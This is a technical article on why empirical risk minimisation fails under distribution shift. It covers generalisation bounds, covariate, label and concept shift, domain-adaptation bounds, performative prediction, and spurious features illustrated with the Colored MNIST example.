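# Why empirical risk minimisation fails under distribution shift, and how robust and fair learning modify it

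## What is empirical risk minimisation, and what does it guarantee?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses, from a set of candidate models, the one with the lowest average loss on the training examples. Most supervised machine learning follows this rule. *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1991) points out that least squares and maximum likelihood are both instances of it, so the rule was in use long before it had a name or a theory of when it works. Under certain assumptions, the chosen model will do nearly as well on new data as the best candidate in the set. One assumption is that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. This assumption often fails in practice, and much of robust and fair machine learning consists of changes to the ERM formula.

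### The terms, for a spam filter

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces learning with the task of filtering spam. Each example is a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an e-mail and the label $y$ is 1 if the user marked it as spam and 0 if not. A model $f$ maps an e-mail $x$ to a predicted label $f(x)$. The loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how wrong the prediction is on one example. The simplest choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.

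What the user cares about is mail that has not arrived yet. Suppose that e-mails and their labels come from some probability distribution $P$. The risk of a model is its expected loss over that distribution:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

With the 0–1 loss, this is the probability that the filter gets a random new e-mail wrong. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows $P$. What the learner has is a training set of $n$ labelled e-mails, and on those it can compute the empirical risk:

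$$\hat R_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

ERM puts this average in the place of the unknown expectation and minimises it over a hypothesis class $\mathcal F$, the set of candidate models:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal F} \hat R_n(f).$$

The restriction to a class is essential. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a filter that memorises every e-mail the user has marked as spam. Its empirical risk is zero (unless the user gave two identical e-mails different labels), but it lets through any spam message that differs from the old ones even by a single character. If $\mathcal F$ contains all possible functions, the memoriser is among the minimisers, and a low empirical risk is no evidence of a low risk.

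A much smaller class has 1,000 filters, one for each word on a list fixed in advance. Each filter marks an e-mail as spam exactly when the e-mail contains its word. ERM picks the filter that makes the fewest mistakes on the training e-mails. These filters are crude, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow.

### The guarantee for a finite class

Start with a single filter, chosen before anyone looks at the training mail: the one for the word "refund", say. Its loss on each training e-mail is 0 or 1, and the expected value of each loss is $R_P(f)$. The empirical risk is the average of $n$ such numbers. By the law of large numbers it converges to $R_P(f)$ as $n$ grows, but that gives no rate for any particular $n$. Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, supplied one. For independent losses between 0 and 1,

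$$\Pr\left(|\hat R_n(f) - R_P(f)| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 95% confidence, the empirical risk of the "refund" filter on 10,000 e-mails is within about 1.4 percentage points of its true risk. The bound is much looser for small samples. In the lecture notes *Some Statistical Learning Theory*, the one-sided version, also at 95% confidence, is 39 points for 10 examples and 12 points for 100.

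The same inequality cannot be applied directly to $\hat f$. Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, explains that the choice of $\hat f$ depends on the whole training set, so its losses on the training examples are no longer independent of one another. For example, suppose 1,000 filters each flip a fair coin for every e-mail and are tested on 100 e-mails. Every filter has a true risk of 50%, but ERM selects the one with the fewest mistakes, which will typically make only about 34.

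The remedy is to control all the filters at once. The union bound is the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each filter separately and add up:

$$\Pr\left(\exists f \in \mathcal F:\ |\hat R_n(f) - R_P(f)| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2|\mathcal F|\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Now set the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$. As Kakade writes it in *Concentration and ERM*, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model in the class satisfies

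$$|\hat R_n(f) - R_P(f)| \le \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal F|) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A statement of this kind, in which a single $\varepsilon$ holds for every function in $\mathcal F$ and shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, is called uniform convergence. It applies to $\hat f$ however the learner chose it, because $\hat f$ is in $\mathcal F$.

What remains is to compare $\hat f$ with $f^*$, the model in the class with the lowest true risk:

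$$R_P(\hat f) \le \hat R_n(\hat f) + \varepsilon \le \hat R_n(f^*) + \varepsilon \le R_P(f^*) + 2\varepsilon.$$

The outer inequalities follow from uniform convergence, applied to $\hat f$ and to $f^*$. The middle one holds because, by the definition of ERM, no model in the class has a lower empirical risk than $\hat f$. The excess risk, $R_P(\hat f) - R_P(f^*)$, is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$.

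For the one-word filters, $|\mathcal F| = 1{,}000$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Then $\ln 2000 \approx 7.60$ and $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$, and

$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{10.60}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.023.$$

With 95% confidence, all 1,000 filters have true errors within about 2.3 percentage points of their empirical errors, and the chosen filter's true error is within about 4.6 points of the best filter's. If the chosen filter misclassifies 18% of the training mail, its true error is at most 20.3%, and no other filter has a true error below 15.7%.

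The gap grows only logarithmically with the size of the class. Going from one filter to 1,000 widens it from 1.4 points to 2.3, and a million filters would widen it only to about 3.0. Halving the gap takes four times as many examples. If some model in the class makes no errors at all, the gap shrinks much faster as examples are added. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that ERM then has a risk of at most $\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)/n$, which is about 0.1 points for the same numbers.

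ERM will reliably find a filter nearly as good as the best one in $\mathcal F$, but if every one-word filter is poor, that filter will be poor too. A richer class may contain a better model, but it also has a larger $\varepsilon$, so choosing $\mathcal F$ means trading off the error of its best model against $\varepsilon$.

### Where the assumptions enter

The derivation assumes that the training examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution $P$. It uses independence and identical distribution for different purposes.

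The exponential term in Hoeffding's inequality comes from the independence of the examples. If the 10,000 e-mails consisted of 100 copies each of 100 distinct messages, the sample would be only as informative as 100 examples, and $\varepsilon$ would be 23 percentage points instead of 2.3.

The averages can converge even if the examples are not identically distributed. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* requires only that the variables be independent and bounded for their sum to concentrate around its expectation. If half of the training mail came from a law firm and half from a school, the empirical risk would still converge, but to the average of the risk on the firm's mail and the risk on the school's. For the limit to be $R_P(f)$, each example has to come from $P$.

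The union bound uses neither assumption, and nor does the chain of inequalities for $\hat f$ and $f^*$ once uniform convergence is in hand.

Applying the guarantee to future data also requires identical distribution, because $R_P$ is the error rate on tomorrow's mail only if that mail also follows $P$. The derivation does not involve the test distribution $Q$, and bounds that allow $Q$ to differ from $P$ need extra terms. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why ERM can fall short: the data may be scarce, noise or annotation errors may have corrupted them, and the conditions of deployment may differ from those of training. The guarantee quantifies the effect of scarce data but assumes that the other two problems are absent.

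### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

A spam filter might mark an e-mail as spam when the percentage of its letters that are capitals exceeds a threshold. The threshold can take infinitely many values, so the class $\mathcal F$ of such filters is infinite. The term $\ln|\mathcal F|$ is then infinite and the bound is useless.

Computers store numbers in finitely many bits, so every class used in practice is finite, but the finite-class bound still doesn't help much. Sutherland considers an image-recognition network that takes up 100 megabytes, or 800 million bits. The natural logarithm of the number of possible networks is about 554 million, and the bound requires about 28 billion examples to guarantee an excess error of at most 20 percentage points with only 50% confidence. The bound is this loose because it relies on the union bound, which counts two networks separately even if they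 differ by 0.00001 in a single parameter and make nearly the same predictions.

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a better way to count. They had a draft of their results in 1966, announced them in a three-page note in 1968, and published the proofs in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971). Machine learning motivated the work from the start. In the introduction to the 1968 note, which Bottou (2013) quotes in *In hindsight*, they wrote that a uniform law of large numbers "is necessary in the construction of learning algorithms".

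Their idea is to count the different sets of predictions that a class can produce on a given sample, however many models produce each. For example, infinitely many thresholds yield only $n+1$ labellings of $n$ e-mails. The proof introduces a second, imaginary sample of the same size. If some model's empirical risk on the real sample is far from its true risk, then its empirical risks on the two samples probably differ too, and that difference depends only on how the model labels the $2n$ examples. The union bound can then run over labellings instead of models. The growth function of the class is the largest number of labellings it can produce on $n$ points, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that this function either equals $2^n$ for every $n$ or stays below a polynomial in $n$. In the polynomial case, the exponential term in the bound shrinks faster than the number of labellings grows, so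 uniform convergence holds for every $P$.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the largest $d$ for which the class can label some set of $d$ points in all $2^d$ ways, which is also the largest $n$ at which the growth function equals $2^n$. Thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1, because a rule that accepts everything above a cutoff cannot accept the lower of two points without also accepting the higher. Intervals have VC dimension 2, axis-aligned rectangles in the plane have 4, and linear rules in $k$ dimensions have $k+1$. The VC dimension often equals the number of parameters, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a one-parameter class, built from the function $\sin(\theta x)$, whose VC dimension is infinite.

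In the guarantee, $d$ takes over the role of $\ln|\mathcal F|$. The number of examples needed for a gap of $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. For binary classification with the 0–1 loss, a finite VC dimension is also necessary. Where it is infinite, then for any learning algorithm and any sample size there is a distribution on which some model in the class makes no errors at all, while the algorithm has at least a one-in-seven chance of ending up with an error of 12.5% or more. (This equivalence does not extend to every kind of learning problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that some are learnable without uniform convergence.)

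The bound is weak when $d$ is large relative to $n$. Vapnik says that even an empirical risk of zero then does not guarantee a small probability of error. This applies to overparameterised models, which have enough parameters to fit every training example exactly.

### From the formula to a training run

The 0–1 loss is hard to minimise. A small change in the parameters usually changes no prediction, so the loss stays the same and doesn't show which direction would reduce it. Exact minimisation is NP-hard in general, even for linear classifiers. Practitioners therefore minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. In binary classification, a model that misclassifies an example has given the correct label a probability of one half or less, so its cross-entropy on that example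 is at least 1 bit. A low average cross-entropy therefore implies a low error rate. The guarantee also applies to the surrogate risk if the surrogate loss is bounded.

Regularisation means adding a penalty on complexity to the empirical risk. The commonest form, weight decay, minimises

$$\hat R_n(f_w) + \gamma \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $w$ is the vector of the model's parameters and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Vapnik justifies it through what he calls structural risk minimisation: arrange the models in nested classes of growing VC dimension, minimise the empirical risk within each, and pick the class with the lowest sum of empirical risk and $\varepsilon$. A larger $\gamma$ corresponds to a smaller class. He reports results for a five-layer network that reads handwritten and printed digits from US mail. Plain ERM gave an error of 5.1% on the test digits, and a method that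 included a special form of weight decay brought the same architecture down to 4.1%. (People make about 2.5%.)

Stochastic gradient descent is the usual way to minimise empirical risk. At each step the computer takes a small random batch of training examples, computes the gradient of their average loss, and moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction. The batch gradient equals the gradient of the full empirical risk on average, so the procedure tends to reduce that risk without using all the data at each step. For a neural network, it is not guaranteed in general to reach the minimum, but the excess risk is still bounded because uniform convergence holds for every model in the class. If training stops at a model whose empirical risk is $\eta$ above the minimum, its excess risk is at most $2\varepsilon + \eta$.

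### Next-token prediction as ERM

Pretraining a large language model fits the same formula. The input $x$ is the text so far, the label $y$ is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss is cross-entropy. Its average over the training text is the empirical risk, which pretraining reduces by gradient descent. The labels come from the text itself, so no annotator is needed.

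*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) models the training data as $n$ independent documents and defines the risk as the expected cross-entropy on a new document from the same distribution. Independence is a reasonable idealisation for documents but false for the tokens within one, since each token depends on those before it.

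Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, avoid this problem by using Azuma's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's inequality for dependent sequences. They compare the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text. These deviations average out even though the tokens are dependent, so every token can count as a data point. The argument needs a bounded loss, and cross-entropy is unbounded, so they mix a little of the uniform distribution into the model's predictions to bound it.

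They also replace the term $\ln|\mathcal F|$ by dividing the failure probability $\delta$ unequally among the models in the union bound. Models that compress to a smaller file get a larger share, so the term for each model depends on its own compressed size instead of the number of models in $\mathcal F$. Lotfi and colleagues used this method to obtain bounds lower than the loss from guessing tokens uniformly at random, for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. Their earlier *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) had such bounds only for compressed versions of GPT-2 that produced ungrammatical text.

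A rough calculation shows why this works. At two bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 billion bits. Multiplying by $\ln 2$ gives about 97 billion, which replaces $\ln|\mathcal F|$ in the bound. The training text that Lotfi and colleagues used has 1.2 trillion tokens. Dividing 97 billion by twice the number of tokens and taking the square root bounds the gap at about 0.2 times the range of the loss. This is loose but still a real constraint, and it comes from the same kind of bound that required 28 billion images for a 100-megabyte network.

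Unlike the i.i.d. version, their bound applies only to contexts that occurred in the training text, with the next token drawn afresh. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) prove a result for new documents. They show that minimising next-token loss over recurrent neural networks, an older architecture than the transformer, can yield a model whose continuations cannot be distinguished from real ones by any algorithm of bounded description length that examines only the next $k$ tokens. The new documents in their theorem still come from the training distribution.

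## Which part of the guarantee fails when the test distribution changes?

The ERM guarantee still bounds $R_P(\hat f)$ when the test distribution $Q$ differs from $P$. What fails is the use of $R_P(\hat f)$ as a forecast of the error on new data. That error is now

$$R_Q(\hat f) = R_P(\hat f) + \left[R_Q(\hat f) - R_P(\hat f)\right],$$

and the guarantee covers only the first term. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the bracket as a separate quantity that needs its own assumptions. More data from $P$ will shrink $\varepsilon$ but leave the bracket as it was.

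The bracketed term can be very large. The one-word spam filter misclassifies 18% of its training mail. If $Q$ is the distribution of exactly those e-mails, the filter's error under $Q$ is 100%, and a million more e-mails from $P$ would only make the estimate of its error under $P$ more precise. Spammers produce something like this $Q$ when they keep sending the messages that got through.

Even unlimited data would not guarantee good performance under $Q$. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* that the exact minimiser of $R_P$ can be nearly perfect under $P$ and fail under a $Q$ that differs only in how often some causally irrelevant attribute occurs with each label.

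The bracketed term can also be negative, since $Q$ may contain more of the cases that the model handles well. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) describes classes of Boolean functions that an efficient learner can learn from some training distribution, but not when the training distribution must match the test distribution.

### What can change

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways,

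$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y),$$

and most of the standard names for shifts refer to the factor that changes.

In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter trained on current users' mail and then adapted for a new user. The new user gets different mail, but users generally agree on what is spam.

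In label shift, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. Suppose the word "refund" occurs in 40% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. When 20% of all mail is spam, half of the messages containing the word are spam. If a spam campaign with the same wording raises the share of spam to 60%, then 86% of them are. The best prediction for a given e-mail has changed, although the wording of spam and legitimate mail has not.

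In concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes. For example, a user who used to want a shop's newsletter starts marking it as spam, so the same e-mail now has a different label.

Subpopulation shift changes the proportions of the groups that make up the data. If a filter gets 5% of a law firm's mail wrong and 30% of a school's, its error is 17.5% on an even mixture and 27.5% when nine tenths of the mail comes from the school. No mixture can push the error above 30%, so the training data still limit how far it can rise, as long as no new group appears and the mail within each group stays the same. Yi and colleagues study this kind of shift. One of their examples is a set of celebrity photographs in which the label is hair colour, the attribute is gender, and the groups are the combinations of the two.

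These categories overlap (label shift is subpopulation shift with the labels as groups), and choosing one is an empirical claim about which part of the distribution stays the same. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the most common mistake is to name the shift without checking that this part is stable. For example, an accountant may want the bank circulars that everyone else marks as spam, so for that user there is concept shift as well as covariate shift.

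### Shift that the model causes

Deploying a model can also change the distribution. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution that arises once a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use, and define the performative risk as

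$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal D(\theta)}\,[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)].$$

Here $\theta$ determines both the loss and the distribution, so the average loss on a fixed training set does not estimate the performative risk of other models.

The usual response is to retrain on the new data, but deploying the retrained model changes the distribution again. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is optimal for the distribution it induces, so that retraining returns the same model. They illustrate this with a biased coin. As a numerical example, let $x$ be $+1$ or $-1$, let the model predict heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta x$, and let the true probability be $\tfrac12 + 0.2x + 0.2\theta x$, which depends on the model through $\theta$. A model trained before any deployment has $\theta = 0.2$. Deploying it moves the true slope to 0.24. Repeated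 retraining then gives $\theta = 0.24$, then 0.248, and converges to the stable value of 0.25.

This stable model has a performative risk of 0.188 under squared loss, higher than the 0.183 of a model with $\theta = 1/3$. The second model's predictions are more extreme than the outcomes warrant, but they push the coin further from 50:50 and so make it easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the distribution is not too sensitive to the model's parameters. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that online algorithms converge to stability without any condition on the distribution $\mathcal D$, provided their average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

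### A line fitted to a curve

Covariate shift may sound harmless, because the right answer for each input stays the same. Whether it is harmless depends on the hypothesis class. Let $y = x^2$ exactly, let $x$ be uniform on $[0,1]$ in training, and let the class consist of straight lines with squared loss. The best slope is the covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ divided by the variance of $x$:

$$\frac{1/4 - 1/6}{1/12} = 1.$$

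The line must also pass through the point of means, $(1/2, 1/3)$, so its equation is $y = x - 1/6$. If the inputs move to $[1,2]$, the line predicts about 1.83 at $x = 2$, where the right answer is 4.

| Model | Mean squared error on $[0,1]$ | Mean squared error on $[1,2]$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x - 1/6$ | 1/180 | 241/180 |
| $3x - 13/6$ | 241/180 | 1/180 |
| $x^2$ | 0 | 0 |

The first line's error is 241 times larger on $[1,2]$ than on $[0,1]$, although another line in the class does as well on $[1,2]$ as the first does on $[0,1]$. More examples from $[0,1]$ don't help, because ERM still converges to the first line. If the class contains quadratics, three distinct examples are enough to find $x^2$, which is correct everywhere.

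The covariate shift did harm because the class was misspecified, meaning it did not contain the true relationship between $x$ and $y$. No function in a misspecified class matches that relationship everywhere, so the best fit depends on where the inputs lie.

### When plain maximum likelihood is optimal

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, turn this observation into a general theorem. Maximum likelihood is ERM with the negative log-likelihood as the loss. If some parameter vector gives the true $P(y \mid x)$, and $Q$ has the same conditional distribution, then the excess risk of maximum likelihood under $Q$ is, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, at most

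$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\left(\mathcal I_Q\, \mathcal I_P^{-1}\right)}{n}.$$

The Fisher information matrices $\mathcal I_P$ and $\mathcal I_Q$ measure how steeply the expected loss rises under each distribution as the parameters move away from their true values. The inverse $\mathcal I_P^{-1}$ reflects how imprecisely the training data determine the parameters, and $\mathcal I_Q$ measures how much the resulting errors raise the loss on the test inputs.

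Ge and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for every algorithm. Maximum likelihood is therefore minimax optimal up to a constant factor, meaning that no method, even one that uses knowledge of the test inputs, can reduce the worst-case error over the possible true parameters by more than that factor.

The shift can still increase the error of an optimal method. With Gaussian noise added to the labels in the quadratic example, the trace is 3 if the test inputs come from $[0,1]$ and 255 if they come from $[1,2]$, so reaching the same excess error takes 85 times as many examples. The excess error still goes to zero as $n$ grows, which doesn't happen for the straight lines however much data there is.

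The theorem also requires the gradients and second derivatives of the empirical risk to concentrate around their expectations, the third derivatives of the loss to be bounded, and the empirical risk to have a single minimum. The training inputs must carry information about every parameter, or $\mathcal I_P^{-1}$ does not exist. The sample size $n$ must exceed a threshold that is polynomial in the number of parameters. For logistic regression with $d$ inputs, the derived threshold grows as $d^4$, though it may not be tight. The theorem does not require the training and test distributions to overlap.

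If the model class is misspecified, maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong model even when a version that weights each example by the ratio of test to training density, $Q(x)/P(x)$, converges to the right one. The guarantee for the weighted version requires this ratio to be bounded, and it is unbounded when training covers $[0,1]$ and testing covers $[1,2]$.

Ge and colleagues argue that the well-specified case is increasingly relevant because large modern models can represent almost any relationship. But overparameterised models usually have many minima, a case they leave to future work. They also cite a result showing that ERM is suboptimal under covariate shift for some nonparametric classes.

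### Two bounds on the test error

Ben-David and colleagues bound the test error of a classifier without assuming that the class is well specified or that $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For every $f$ in $\mathcal F$,

$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal F\Delta\mathcal F}(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

The first term is the error under $P$, which the ordinary guarantee controls. The second is a divergence between the two input distributions, as seen by the class:

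$$\tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal F\Delta\mathcal F}(P,Q) = \sup_{f,f'\in\mathcal F}\left|\Pr_P[f(x)\ne f'(x)] - \Pr_Q[f(x)\ne f'(x)]\right|.$$

The second term is large if two models in the class agree on nearly all training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. The third term, $\lambda$, is the lowest value of $R_P(g) + R_Q(g)$ that any single model $g$ in the class achieves.

The proof starts from the fact that if $f$ is wrong on a test input, then either $g$ is wrong on it or $f$ and $g$ disagree, so $R_Q(f) \le R_Q(g) + \Pr_Q[f \ne g]$. $\Pr_Q[f \ne g]$ exceeds $\Pr_P[f \ne g]$ by at most the divergence. Under $P$, $f$ and $g$ can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which has probability at most $R_P(f) + R_P(g)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

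The divergence involves no labels, so unlabelled test inputs are enough to estimate it. With $m$ inputs from each distribution and a class of VC dimension $v$, the estimate adds a sampling term of

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}}.$$

For the 1,000 one-word filters, whose VC dimension is at most 9, this is at most 54 percentage points with 10,000 e-mails from each distribution and 6.5 points with a million. $\lambda$ cannot be estimated this way because it depends on the test labels.

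Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the first term. Suppose a model $h$ disagrees with each $f$ in the class on at most a fraction $R_P(f) + \epsilon$ of test inputs, for some $\epsilon$. Labelled training data and unlabelled test data are enough to check this. Applying this condition to $g$ gives $\Pr_Q[h \ne g] \le R_P(g) + \epsilon$, so $R_Q(h) \le \lambda + \epsilon$. The bound still includes $\lambda$, and a large divergence can force $\epsilon$ to be large.

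A more practical objection is that the divergence can be large even when nobody would expect a real classifier to fail. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine a classifier of cats and dogs whose training photographs all happen to have a red top-left pixel, while in the test photographs that pixel is yellow. If the model class contains two models that disagree exactly when the pixel is yellow, the divergence term is 1 and the bound is useless.

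Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, measure the shift differently. Their bound applies to the model that ERM selects and to losses that are Lipschitz, meaning that moving a data point by some distance changes its loss by at most $L$ times that distance. Write $J_P$ and $J_Q$ for the lowest risks in the class under $P$ and $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

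$$R_Q(\hat f) - J_Q \le L\, d_W(P,Q) + (J_P - J_Q) + \frac{24\,C}{\sqrt n} + 2M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

In the sensitivity-to-shift term, $d_W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn $P$ into $Q$. It covers labels as well as inputs. The second term is the environment gap, which is negative when the test problem is harder than the training one. The last two terms are the statistical error, and they are the only terms that shrink as $n$ grows. In them, $C$ measures the complexity of the class and $M$ is the largest possible loss.

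This bound follows from the ordinary guarantee in one step, because changing the distribution from $P$ to $Q$ changes the expectation of an $L$-Lipschitz loss by at most $L\,d_W(P,Q)$. In the line-fitting example, the environment gap is zero because the best line has an error of 1/180 on both intervals. The sensitivity term must therefore be at least as large as the whole excess error of 240/180.

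Li and colleagues show that the dependence on distance cannot be improved in general. In their example, the learner picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and has loss $|1 - az|$. All the training data have $z = 1$, so ERM picks $a = 1$, which gives zero training loss. If every test point has $z = 3$, the test loss is 2, while $a = 1/3$ would have given zero test loss. Here $L = 1$ and the distance is 2, so the bound holds with equality.

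Changing one pixel in the photographs moves the data only a short distance, so $d_W$ is small. But $L$ has to hold for every model in the class, and it is very large if any of them reverses its answer when that pixel changes. In that case, the Wasserstein bound is no more useful than the other bound.

### Why some assumption about Q is unavoidable

A better bound would not remove this difficulty, because it is inherent in the problem. Aaronson and colleagues compare two rules for the photographs. One always identifies the animal correctly. The other does so when the top-left pixel is red, but swaps cats and dogs when it is yellow. Both rules have the same loss on every training image, so no number of images from $P$ can distinguish them, yet under $Q$ the first is always right and the second always wrong. Validating on held-out training data does not help, because the pixel is red there too.

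Unlabelled test inputs do not restore the guarantee either. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with points at small, equal intervals on a line. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0. The test inputs are the even-numbered points, whose labels could be all 0 or all 1. The learner receives the same data in both cases, and whatever model it outputs, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so in at least one of them it is wrong half the time or more.

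Covariate shift holds in both worlds, because no input occurs in both training and test data. The divergence for threshold rules is also tiny, since any interval contains almost the same share of odd and even points. These two conditions are not enough because $\lambda$ is large in the second world, where no threshold rule does well on both sets. A companion theorem shows that covariate shift and a small $\lambda$ are not enough without a small divergence. By the bound above, a small divergence and a small $\lambda$ together are enough. Neither negative result applies to the theorem of Ge and colleagues, which also assumes that one parametric model is correct on all inputs and that the training inputs determine its parameters.

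*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) considers regular, smooth relationships that a learner can estimate well inside the training range. Two such relationships may be almost identical inside that range and diverge outside it. Unless the sample is large enough to detect the small difference inside the range, any selection rule that uses only training-distribution data, including cross-validation, is limited in how often it can pick the right one. This problem differs from the one in the "no free lunch" theorem, which concerns a world where labels at different inputs are unrelated and nothing can be learned.

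Assumptions about how $P$ and $Q$ are related can restore a guarantee. One such assumption is that any event with probability at least $\varepsilon$ under $Q$ has at least a fraction $\rho$ of that probability under $P$. Aaronson and colleagues show that, if the class contains the true rule, the usual sample-size bound then holds with $\varepsilon\rho$ in place of $\varepsilon$. This assumption rules out the yellow-pixel example, because the pixel never occurs in training. For such cases they instead assume sparsity, meaning that the true rule and the learned one each depend on at most $k$ features, and that $P$ and $Q$ agree on the distribution of those features. All other features may change arbitrarily. If "cat or dog" counts as one feature and $k = 1$, the swapping rule is excluded, because it also depends on the pixel. Agreement on only the features that the true rule uses would not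 be enough, since the learned rule might use others.

Each change to the ERM objective relies on an assumption about $Q$. Reweighting by $Q(x)/P(x)$ assumes that $P(y \mid x)$ is stable and that the training data cover the test inputs. Distributionally robust optimisation assumes that $Q$ lies in or near a chosen ambiguity set. Methods that look for invariant relationships assume that relationships found in every training environment will also hold in the test environment. Labelled data from $P$ and unlabelled inputs from $Q$ cannot by themselves determine $Q(y \mid x)$. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly concludes that models that output a set of possible labels cannot have a useful guarantee for every class without test labels or a restriction on $Q(y \mid x)$.

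## Why does empirical risk minimisation rely on features that stop working?

A classifier trained on photographs of cows in pastures and camels in deserts may learn to recognise the background and then misclassify a cow on a beach. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but predicts it differently, or not at all, in the test data.

ERM can use a spurious feature for two reasons. First, the feature may carry information about the label that the rest of the input lacks. Using it then lowers the true training risk $R_P$, so more data from $P$ will not stop ERM from relying on it. Second, training may use the background even when a stable feature, such as the animal's shape, already determines the label. A model that ignored the background could then have the lowest possible $R_P$, so the reliance comes from the finite sample and the training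 procedure.

### When the spurious feature lowers the true risk

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a dataset that isolates the first problem. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits, and labelled the digits 0–4 as 0 and 5–9 as 1. They then flipped each label with a probability of 25%, so the digit's shape predicts the final label 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured images with a final label of 1 red and those with 0 green, but swapped the colours for 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Colour therefore predicts the final label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but 10% of the time at test.

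ERM pools the two training environments. They are the same size (30,000 images each in the version that *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes), so colour is right for 85% of the pooled images. Given the label, errors in shape and colour are independent, which gives these proportions:

| | Colour right | Colour wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shape right | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| Shape wrong | 21.25% | 3.75% |

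The two cues disagree on 32.5% of the images, and colour is right on about 65% of those. The best predictor under $P$ therefore follows colour on every image. It is 85% accurate in training and 10% at test, while a rule that used only shape would be 75% accurate in both.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and solves it exactly for squared loss. On a scale from −1 to 1, the ERM solution outputs 0.89 when both cues indicate label 1, and 0.31 when only colour does. Its loss in the test environment is 0.985, compared with 0.5 for always outputting 0 and 0.375 for using only shape.

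A real network behaves much like the colour rule. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network with ERM, and it scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. No rule can be right on more than 85% of new images from $P$, so the network must have memorised some of the flipped labels. The same kind of network trained on greyscale images scored 73.0% at test, so the shapes were not too hard to learn. Invariant risk minimisation, the method the dataset was designed to test, scored 66.9% at test.

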